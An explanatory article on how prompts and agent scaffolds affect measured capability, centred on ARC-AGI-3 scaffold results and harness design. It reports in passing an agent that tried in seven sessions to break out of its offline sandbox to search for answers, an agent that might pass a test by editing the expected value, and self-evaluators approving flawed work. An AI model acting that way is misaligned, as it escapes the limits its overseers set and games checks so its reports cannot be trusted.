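# Whether prompts and scaffolds can close capability gaps in AI agents, and the side effects they have

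## What prompts and scaffolds change in an agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or clicking a button. A program carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new text. The agent's scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is everything around the model that makes this possible: the instructions, the tools, the memory and the code that controls the loop.

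Agents now write software, search the web and handle office paperwork, with uneven results. A capability gap is the difference between an agent's performance and some reference level, such as the performance of a skilled person. Retraining the model is one way to narrow the gap, but only a few companies can retrain the strongest models. Anyone who can call a model can rewrite its instructions or rebuild its scaffold. Researchers disagree about how much such changes achieve, whether the gains carry over to other tasks and models, and what unwanted behaviour comes with them.

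### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer maintains a small library for calendar dates. One function counts the days in a booking, and a test that expects 30 gets 29. The programmer asks a coding agent to fix the failing test. The agent then follows the pattern that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), a description of the working directory, and the programmer's request. The model receives this prompt and generates text, either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here, a sensible first request is to run the test. The scaffold runs it, appends the output (expected 30, got 29) to the prompt and queries the model again. The model might next request a search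 for the function, then an edit, then a second run of the test. When the model produces a message without a tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the programmer.

The model retains nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that, for Claude models, the scaffold has to send the past actions and tool descriptions again at every turn. A change to the scaffold can alter an agent's behaviour so much because the model works only from the text the scaffold sends and affects the world only through what the scaffold executes.

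Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a comparison of agents on medical tasks, put the loop into symbols. A scaffold *h* consists of three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*. At step *t* the agent is in a state *s*, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. In simplified notation, one step is then

$$\text{context}_t = C(s_t), \quad \text{action}_t \sim m(\text{context}_t), \quad (\text{observation}_t,\, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\text{action}_t,\, s_t,\, x)$$

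*C* builds the context, the model *m* samples an action from it, and *U* executes the action on the task *x*, returning an observation and a new state. The loop repeats until the stopping rule *T* ends it. The model contributes only the sampling step, and a builder can rewrite the rest without any training.

### The parts of a scaffold

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold into six parts: what the model observes, how the scaffold builds the model's context, the control loop, the available actions, stored state, and verification. Researchers worked out the value of these parts bit by bit, starting with the instructions, which are the easiest to change.

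Changing only the instructions is a prompt intervention. For the failing test, a useful instruction would be "reproduce the failure before editing, and leave the test file alone". Without it, an agent might make the test pass by changing the expected value from 30 to 29, which would leave the bug in place. Prompts can also shape how the model reasons before it acts. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave a Google model a few worked examples that included written thoughts among the actions and observations. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the model completed 71% of tasks with the best of six such prompts and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. Without thoughts, the model failed to break goals into smaller ones or lost track of where things were. In the date library, an equivalent thought would be that the test counts both the first and the last day while the function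 leaves one out. On question-answering tasks, a failure characteristic of ReAct was that the model got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions.

"ReAct-style" now describes most simple agents, but the explanation for ReAct's gains is in doubt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance in ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, and finds that interleaving thoughts with actions did not account for it. Prompting also has limits. It addresses how to ask, as Guo and colleagues put it, so it cannot supply missing knowledge or keep track of a situation that changes as the agent acts. Instructions also take up room in the prompt, so some builders store them as skills, which are reusable written guidance for a kind of task. In Anthropic's version, the prompt contains only a short description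 of each skill, and the agent opens the full text when a task requires it.

Prompt length matters because every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can take in at once, and the prompt grows with each tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn. Codex uses compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. This could let a long search through the date library continue when it would otherwise have stopped, but the shorter version might omit the instruction to leave the test file alone.

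A scaffold can also carry memory from one attempt to the next. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes down what went wrong. The scaffold adds the last few of these notes to the prompt for the next try. Over 12 rounds, this agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. A plain ReAct agent, which could also start again after a failure, stopped improving after six or seven rounds. Many of its failures came from acting as if it held an object it had never picked up, and the written notes removed almost all of these. In the date library, a note might record that changing the loop broke the leap-year test and that the error is in the return line, so the agent would not repeat the same bad repair.

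The method requires a signal that an attempt failed. In their question-answering experiments, Shinn and colleagues got that signal by comparing the agent's answer with the correct answer, which a user seldom has. A failing test provides the signal without requiring the correct answer.

The tools themselves became an object of design with SWE-agent. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argued that a language model is a new kind of computer user, and that an interface built for people may suit it badly. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, 300 real bugs from public Python projects. The agent fixed 18.0% of them, against 11.0% with an ordinary shell. They then changed one feature at a time:

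| Change to the interface | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| No dedicated edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| File viewer shows the whole file instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No dedicated search command | 15.7% |
| Full history kept instead of recent outputs only | 15.0% |

Adding a tool can make an agent perform worse. An agent with a search tool that showed matches one by one did worse than an agent with no search tool, because it tended to step through every match until it ran short of money or context.

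The syntax check is a form of error feedback. When an edit would break the file, the scaffold discards it and shows the model the error. Yang and colleagues found that an attempt at editing eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a single failed edit, so catching errors early helps a good deal. If the agent drops a parenthesis while repairing the day count and there is no check, the next test run fails for a new reason and the agent may start chasing that. But about half of the bugs that SWE-agent left unfixed involved a wrong or too narrow repair, which a syntax check doesn't catch. These figures also come from a 2023 model, and a current one may need less help with editing.

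Control code is ordinary program logic that leaves nothing to the model's discretion. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists such parts as retry logic, safety limits and a verifier that checks whether the agent has completed the task. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a typical mistake that these parts could prevent: the agent submits an answer without checking it, although it has plenty of budget left. An instruction could remind the agent to check. Control code could go further and block a final message unless the tests have run since the last edit.

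Some scaffolds add roles, usually by calling the same model with different prompts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) describes two common designs and reports that the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 points. In the first design, a planner divides the task, an actor carries out the pieces, and a rater decides whether the work is finished or needs revision. In the second, the model writes a plan without access to tools, and a fresh prompt carries it out. A planner could stop the agent from editing before it has located the fault. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that in many of the remaining failures, the agent takes its own check as proof that the task is done. A reviewer addresses this error. For example, if the coding agent reran only the test it was asked about, a reviewer that runs the whole suite would find any other test the repair broke.

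### The elicitation gap

An agent's score therefore depends on the model *m*, the scaffold *h* and the set of tasks *X*. We write this score as *S*(*m*, *h*, *X*), the average result over the tasks and over repeated runs. Published results tend to record the model and omit the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that readers then interpret the same score in three incompatible ways: as a fact about the model when they compare models, about the benchmark when they track progress in the field, and about the agent when they decide what to deploy.

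Part of a capability gap may come from the scaffold alone. That part is the elicitation gap, the best score that the model could reach with any scaffold minus the score it reaches with the present one:

$$G(m, h, X) = \max_{h' \in H} S(m, h', X) - S(m, h, X)$$

Here *H* is the set of scaffolds under consideration, which includes the present scaffold, so the gap cannot be negative. For GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, with the ordinary shell as the present scaffold, the gap is at least 7 points, based on figures from Yang and colleagues.

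Evaluators treat a measured score as a lower bound on a model's ability, because nobody can try every scaffold and the model might do better with an untested one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which uses a single ReAct-style scaffold, presents its results as a conservative lower bound for this reason. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further, concluding that evaluations cannot set an upper bound at all, since there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out the best a model can do. Its example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skills on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that two researchers later raised performance on the same benchmark by up to 20 times, using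 methods that included tools and step-by-step reasoning.

The bound holds only under some conditions. A lucky run can score above the true average, and so can the best of many noisy scores. The set *H* also needs a limit, because a scaffold that contains the answers would make the maximum a perfect score whatever the model can do. METR sets the limit at what is reachable with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that there is always some further way to improve a score, so no clear boundary exists. Any figure for the elicitation gap therefore depends on how far the evaluators searched for improvements.

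### Three meanings of closing a gap

In the simplest sense, a scaffold closes a capability gap when it raises an agent's score on one benchmark. That may be all that matters to a company whose agent does only one job.

A stricter reading requires an ability that carries over to new tasks. A task-specific scaffold has instructions, tools or control code written for one kind of task, while a general scaffold runs unchanged across different kinds. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. Task-specific scaffolds have raised scores on it, but the official leaderboard excludes them on the grounds that they would measure the human intelligence that went into their design. METR guards against the same problem by having testers improve an agent on one set of tasks and score it on another. A much higher score on the practice set suggests that the improvements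 fit only those tasks. The UK AI Security Institute says in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that current methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks. SWE-agent is a partial exception, because its interface transferred to another model, though on the same kind of task. Its designers built the interface for GPT-4 Turbo, which fixed 12.5% of the bugs in the full SWE-bench with it, and Claude 3 Opus fixed 10.5% using the same one.

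The third meaning is a gain from the same amount of computation. Planners, reviewers and repeated attempts all use more computation, and an agent might have done as well by using it in some simpler way. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, raised average scores in two game environments by changing one instruction, but token use rose as well, and the experiments cannot separate the effect of better procedure from that of additional computation. SWE-agent's improvement added fairly little cost, at $1.67 per fixed bug against $1.46 for the shell. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. For most of the techniques they surveyed, the increase was more than fivefold, and for some more than 20-fold.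 This suggests that scaffolds take much less computation than retraining, but it does not show whether one scaffold beats another when both use the same amount.

People in the field hold three views, and they often differ over which of these meanings they have in mind. The first is that models already have more ability than ordinary scaffolds bring out, so better prompts and scaffolds can close much of the gap. The AI Security Institute, for example, speaks of unlocking "latent" abilities. The second is that lasting progress comes from the model and that scaffolds go out of date because, as Anthropic puts it, they encode assumptions about what the model cannot do. People who hold this view care less about today's score than about whether a gain will last when the next model arrives. The third is that the answer depends on what makes a particular agent fail. This is close to the central claim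 of *Finding the Right Fit*, that a scaffold's value depends on the model and the task.

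## The case that better scaffolds uncover ability the model already has

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that its scaffold keeps it from using one it has. Researchers who expect much from scaffolds think that scaffolds cause low scores more often than published results suggest. *VISTA* (Kaiming He, 2026), which presents a scaffold for visual games, argues that models that accept both images and text already reason well, and that a suitable scaffold can let them use this ability in many kinds of interactive task.

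The most striking evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar environments mentioned above. Scores rose from below 1% to 100% within nine months. Newer models account for much of that rise, but several times in that period, changing the scaffold moved the same model's score by 25 points or more without retraining.

### Games without rules

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes handmade, turn-based games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goal. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply those lessons to harder levels. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells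 in 16 possible colours and a set of legal actions at each step.

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how few moves the agent needs. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* provides the human figures for comparison, from a controlled study of 458 people, and presents a benchmark of 135 games. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. An agent loses credit when it fails a level or needs more moves than the baseline, so 100% means that it completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. Only moves in the game count, so an agent can reason or run code between moves for as long as its budget lasts without lowering its score.

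ARC Prize's announcement gives the human score as 100%, which follows from this definition, but OpenAI later estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It runs its official tests of commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which it shares only with the model providers' servers, and keeps a private set for its competition. At launch, frontier AI scored 0.26%, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every frontier model scored below 1%. Two months later, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize attributed the low scores to the models themselves, which made three recurring reasoning errors.

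### What the official scaffold threw away

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. These scores puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers read through the attempts, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model looked confused, as ARC Prize had observed of its predecessor. It spent a long time on each move and made little progress. But the researchers traced much of the confusion to the official scaffold.

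Before it acts, a model like GPT-5.6 Sol reasons in text that the user doesn't see. The official scaffold discarded this text after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. Suppose that at move 12 it works out that a shrinking blue bar shows how many moves remain, and plans a six-step route. At move 13 it sees that it moved left, and perhaps a short note. It has to interpret the bar again, may interpret it differently, and may abandon the route halfway.

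The scaffold also used rolling truncation, dropping the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells is at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most 42 past screens. The first screens it lost were from the start of the game, when it had been trying out the controls. Once truncation began, the model worked with a nearly full context window, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance.

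OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning in the conversation and replacing truncation with compaction, which preserves a summary of the older material. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. After the changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI's two settings closed 25 points of a gap of about 35 if the reference level is the average tester's 48%, but less than a third of the gap if it is the 100% baseline. Extra computation cannot explain the gain, because the settings cut the model's output to about a sixth, since it no longer had to interpret the game afresh at every turn. Rodionov's one-instruction change, by contrast, had raised token use along with scores. OpenAI gives a single score for the two settings together, so their separate contributions are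 unknown.

The 38.3% score comes from the public games and the 7.8% score from the semi-private ones, so comparing them directly makes the improvement look fivefold. On the same games, it was threefold. There is also no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as the harder set, yet GPT-5.6 Sol did better on them.

The same problem affects The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which compares OpenAI's improved score of 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The 30.2% is the official leaderboard score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Kaiming He's starting score for Opus 5 on the public games is 40.68%, slightly above OpenAI's improved score.

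### Writing the rules down as a program

Restoring a model's memory is a modest change compared with Schema, a scaffold by Zeng and colleagues that also prescribes a way of working. They compare this way of working to a physicist's. The model first decides which coloured cells form objects and which properties of those objects matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan.

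Suppose a level contains a green square, a grey line and a yellow cell. The agent presses "up" and the square rises by one cell, so the model writes that rule into a program. A few moves later, the program predicts that the square will pass through the grey line, but the square stops there, so the model adds a rule about walls. Once the program reproduces the moves made so far, the agent can search inside it for a route to the yellow cell, which it assumes is the goal. If reaching the cell does nothing, the agent revises that guess. This method suits the scoring because only moves in the real game count, so the agent can simulate a thousand moves without penalty.

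With Schema, Anthropic's models scored 98.98% on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%. Both figures depend on a rule for second attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 played every game first, and where it scored below 80, the stronger Claude Fable 5 played the game again and the higher score counted. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the second attempt used the same model at a higher reasoning setting. Keeping the higher score raises the average even if second attempts are typically no better than first ones. The 98.98% also combines results from two models, so it doesn't measure the elicitation gap of either one. The 95.35% comes closer to measuring a single model's gap because both attempts used GPT-5.6 Sol.

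In nine of the 25 public games, Opus 5 arrived at much of Schema's method by itself, without the idea Schema's builders had supplied, which was to treat each game as a set of laws to discover and program. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the developer Jeremy Berman gave the model Anthropic's ordinary coding environment, Claude Code, with one command for making moves and a log of what had happened so far. He wrote no code specific to the benchmark and never asked for a simulator or a search program. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games in a single pass. It wrote 269 programs on the way, including code to read the screen in all 25 games, search functions in 23 and a working simulator in nine.

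The whole run cost $540, or about $22 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Berman then ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way, using OpenAI's Codex. It scored 73.7% and needed about three times as many moves as Opus 5. In seven of the 25 sessions, it also tried to break out of its offline sandbox to search the internet for answers, which Opus 5 never did.

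There are now four results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 games:

| Scaffold | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official scaffold | 13.3% |
| Private reasoning kept, with compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex with a move command and a log | 73.7% |
| Schema, with second attempts | 95.35% |

This is probably the best single piece of evidence for latent ability, since the model's weights are the same in every row. But only the first two rows come from a direct comparison. The reasoning settings differ in the later rows, and the last row includes the reruns.

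Other builders reached similar scores with quite different designs, which suggests that the details of Schema matter less than something the scaffolds share. Kaiming He's scaffold shows the model the game as images and keeps every past image unaltered for the model to retrieve when needed. Opus 5 scored 100% with it and used 57.4% fewer moves than people playing for the first time. The chipmaker NVIDIA also reached 100% with Opus 5, but sent the model text grids instead of images. Its agent, AVO, has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA had first used AVO to speed up low-level code for graphics chips, in one case running it continuously for seven days. It then connected AVO to the games through a new interface that borrowed several elements from VISTA.

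All these scaffolds let the model access what it saw and did earlier, and sometimes that may be nearly all it needs. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that keeps the game's history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. The research behind the design, called PRO-LONG, found that this approach used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised scaffold, with similar scores.

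A scaffold with memory and code can still score poorly, though. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May 2026 test in which the foundation adapted OpenClaw, another agent scaffold, to the games and let it use both. OpenClaw scored 5.2%.

NVIDIA reports lifting Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but warns against attributing the difference to AVO, since the reasoning setting and the whole evaluation setup also differed. The 30% also comes from the official leaderboard, while the 100% comes from the public games. The 40.68% on the public games would be a fairer baseline, and the rise would still be about 59 points.

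### One model, two official scores

Anyone can study the public games, so a scaffold may owe part of its success to what its builder learned from them. Testing on the semi-private games removes most of that doubt. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes testing the model on these games with two scaffolds in September 2026. The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The provider adapter uses functions that the model's maker designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and applies compaction in longer conversations, the two settings OpenAI had argued for in July.

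The headline scores were 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard scaffold and 99.9% for $19,000 with the adapter. They come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize ran six such settings with each scaffold:

| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter | Points gained | Cost saved (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $9,000 |
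| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $22,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $29,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $17,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $26,000 |

The adapter raised Astra's score and lowered its cost at every reasoning setting. With the standard scaffold, the score depended heavily on how long Astra thought at each move, but with the adapter it was at least 96.7% at every setting, perhaps because Astra could build on its earlier conclusions and had little left to work out at each turn. In the games it solved both ways, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

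Astra used notes in place of the missing memory. ARC Prize found that it wrote them in a shorthand it had invented, recording where objects were, how the controls worked and which steps remained. The notes were denser and more precise than those of other models, but they evidently did not make up for the lost reasoning.

These results matter more than OpenAI's own experiment because the benchmark's owner ran the test, using games it had held back. OpenAI had used the public games and had a commercial interest in showing that its model was better than its official score. The same two functions made an even larger difference on the held-back games. With the adapter and the reasoning setting at its maximum, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, closing the gap with people by the benchmark's measure.

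The pattern also holds beyond OpenAI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main figures from ARC Prize's latest results, released on December 4, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard scaffold. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the standard scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result with the standard scaffold, 81.2%. Scores with the standard scaffold are also rising, and the gap between Astra's two scores shrank from 37 points to 30 in about three months.

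### Which scaffolds should count

ARC Prize objects that custom scaffolds measure their builders' intelligence. Someone who has played the public games knows that players need to pick out objects, find the controls and watch for counters. A scaffold can contain that knowledge, so the agent scores well without discovering it. The advantage may also be limited to the games the builder had in mind, as it was for a scaffold from Duke University that failed on an unfamiliar game.

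A second reason is fairness. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and machines in the same way, so that no test-taker benefits from additional information or strategy. Its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats an agent's score with such tools as the joint performance of the model and the tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a further argument, that a future AI with general intelligence shouldn't need outside help to solve new tasks.

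OpenAI replies that its two settings contain nothing about the games. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. It argues that the official scaffold lacked functions that every user has, and so measured the model under conditions in which hardly anyone would use it. ARC Prize's own principle of equal treatment arguably supports OpenAI, because the human testers had no scratch pad but could still remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

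Chollet largely accepted the argument. The Decoder reports that he ruled out scaffolds built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge about its format. He allowed general API settings, provided that they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to every developer who uses the company's models. He granted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labeled results for both of its scaffolds. The standard one compares models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the functions its maker designed for it.

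OpenAI's settings are clearly on the permitted side of Chollet's line, but builders do not always agree with him about where their own scaffolds fall. In March 2026, Symbolica announced a high score with its scaffold Agentica. On the forum Hacker News, in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the commenter lairv pointed out that Symbolica did not consider the scaffold specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was entirely specific, and that anyone could see this by reading its prompts.

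Schema would fail Chollet's test because it is presented as a way of playing these games. Berman's setup is harder to classify. Claude Code is a general product, and Berman added only a move command and a log. But the setup lets the model write and run code, which ARC Prize does not allow by default and which its human testers could not do. Whether the 96.2% score measures Opus 5's own ability therefore depends on whether writing its own tools counts as part of that ability or as help with the task. This distinction hardly matters to a company that wants the work done, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how close models are to human learning.

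Tufa Labs, a team in ARC Prize's competition, won the first interim prize with an agent built on a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the team reported that hand-crafted tools hurt the model's performance and that letting it improvise worked better. The team credited its gains to image input and better base models. This supports the idea that the ability is already in the model, but it gives little reason to expect that more elaborate scaffolds will add to it.

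How much a builder can still gain also depends on the scaffold they start with. ARC Prize kept its official scaffold bare so that weaknesses in the models would show, and most of the comparisons that show dramatic gains start from it. A company that runs its agents in Codex already has OpenAI's two settings, so it can't gain the 25 points again. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with a move command and a log already produced 73.7%. Schema added another 22 points, on public games and with second attempts.

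## The case that progress comes from the model and scaffolds go out of date

Claude Opus 5 worked out much of Schema's method by itself in some of the ARC-AGI-3 games. People who expect progress to come from the model see this as the usual pattern, in which a builder adds a part to the scaffold to make up for something the model does badly, and a later model turns out not to need that part.

Anthropic gives two reasons for retesting each part of a scaffold. Each part assumes that the model can't do something unaided, and that assumption may have been wrong from the start or may have become false with a new release. Willison (2025) similarly observes in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that a system prompt (the standing instructions a builder places before every conversation) can often be read as a list of things the model used to do before somebody told it not to.

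An obsolete part of a scaffold still uses tokens and time, and Anthropic warns that it can hold back a model that would do better using its own approach.

People who hold this view can accept the ARC-AGI-3 results. The disagreement is about how long such gains last, and the shrinking gap between Astra's two official scores also gives this view a little support.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The argument goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). It reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods able to use more computation eventually outperformed methods that built in expert knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which leaves expert knowledge as one of the few things they can add. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and vastly more of it becomes available in little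 more time than a research project takes.

The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on deep search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go programs repeated this success 20 years later, using search and also learning by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term" but later plateaus and can even hold back further progress, and that breakthroughs come from search and learning on a larger scale.

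Sutton never mentions scaffolds, so applying his lesson to them is an argument by analogy. The analogy works well for a prompt that specifies how many comments to write or what order to do a job in. Such a prompt contains human knowledge of the task, which should help today's model and hamper a better one if Sutton's pattern holds.

The analogy is weaker for other parts of a scaffold. Search is one of the two methods that Sutton expects to keep scaling with computation, and a scaffold can search, as Schema does when it tries out moves inside a simulated game. Sutton also wants researchers to build in "only the meta-methods" that let an agent discover things for itself, and a plain shell with a place to store files is arguably one of those. So the essay gives a reason to expect written know-how to go out of date, but hardly any reason to expect the same of an environment where the model can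 run code and keep records.

Sutton also doesn't say how long the short term lasts. A company that needs its invoices processed this year can use a scaffold now and discard it when it stops helping. Sutton's practical objection is that work on expert knowledge takes time away from methods that scale. This is a serious objection for a company that trains models, but a builder who can only call someone else's model isn't taking time away from training.

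### Context anxiety

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a built-in count of the tokens, or word fragments, still available in its context window. In autumn 2025, the AI company Cognition found that the model began to summarise its work and rush its decisions as it approached the limit (Fortune, 2025). It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished although plenty of room remained. Its estimates of the remaining space were very precise but consistently too low. Engineers named this pattern "context anxiety".

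When Anthropic was building a scaffold for coding jobs that ran over many sessions, compaction did not solve the problem, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history and could still stop early. Anthropic's engineers turned to context resets, in which the scaffold clears the whole context window and starts a fresh agent that reads a handoff document with the state of the work and the next steps. Sonnet 4.5 could not do long tasks well without resets, but they made runs slower, more expensive and more complicated, and each fresh agent started with only the information in the handoff document.

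Anthropic then tried the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the model no longer stopped early and that the resets had become "dead weight".

The resets are a clear example of a scaffold part going out of date, but an unusual one, because they made up for a quirk of one model that the next model didn't have. *Lost in Context*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traces context anxiety partly to models misjudging how many tokens a task will take, and finds that models can learn strategies that avoid it. If so, models have to get better at judging their own limits, which need not mean greater general ability. This example doesn't show that parts which deal with harder limits, such as the finite size of the context window, will also go out of date.

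Compaction addresses that limit, and newer models have benefited more from it. Anthropic gave three models the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Since the setup was the same, the models account for the difference, which fits the view that progress comes from the model. But compaction was still useful. A larger budget for it raised scores, though only once a model was good enough at choosing what to keep.

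### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) is the fullest record of parts being removed from a scaffold. Prithvi Rajasekaran, who works at Anthropic, wanted Claude to build whole applications without human help from a request of one to four sentences, and divided the work among three agents.

The planner expands the request into a product specification. It avoids technical detail because a mistake there would spread through all the later work. The generator writes the program in sprints, one feature at a time. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it against several criteria. A sprint that falls below the threshold on any criterion fails, and the generator gets a list of faults. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing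 on what will count as done. The agreement for one sprint, which covered a level editor, had 27 criteria.

The evaluator is a separate agent because agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it, even when it is plainly mediocre. Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate agent sceptical than to make the generator critical of itself. In early runs, the evaluator still found real faults, then would "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong, and rewrote the prompt to address them.

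To test what the scaffold added, Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games and ran the request twice with Opus 4.5. A single agent took 20 minutes and $9. It produced an editor that looked reasonable, but the games made with it did not respond to the controls. The full scaffold took six hours and $200 and produced a playable game, although the physics was rough and a wall too high to jump blocked the way. During the run, the evaluator caught faults such as a fill tool that placed tiles only at the two ends of the area it should have filled.

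The difference between a working game and a broken one is real, but each setup was run only once, and the person who built the scaffold judged the results. The planner also expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, so the two runs did not attempt the same product. With the same $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result, or let one agent keep testing and repairing its work for hours. The comparison doesn't show whether three roles work better than either of these simpler options.

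The prompts inside the scaffold also had an effect that Rajasekaran had not foreseen. In an earlier experiment on web page design, the generator and the evaluator both received written grading criteria, which asked for originality among other things and were meant to move Claude away from safe, bland layouts. The criteria did this even on the first draft, before the evaluator had given any feedback. But they included phrases like "the best designs are museum quality", and with that wording the designs drifted towards the same look.

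Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while Rajasekaran was looking for ways to make the scaffold cheaper. The scaffold used sprints to split a long build into pieces the model could handle without losing track of the task. Anthropic expected the new model to sustain long tasks better, so Rajasekaran removed the sprints. The generator then worked coherently for more than two hours in one stretch on a browser program for producing music. Both the resets and the sprints were gone within two model releases.

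### Cutting Claude Code's instructions

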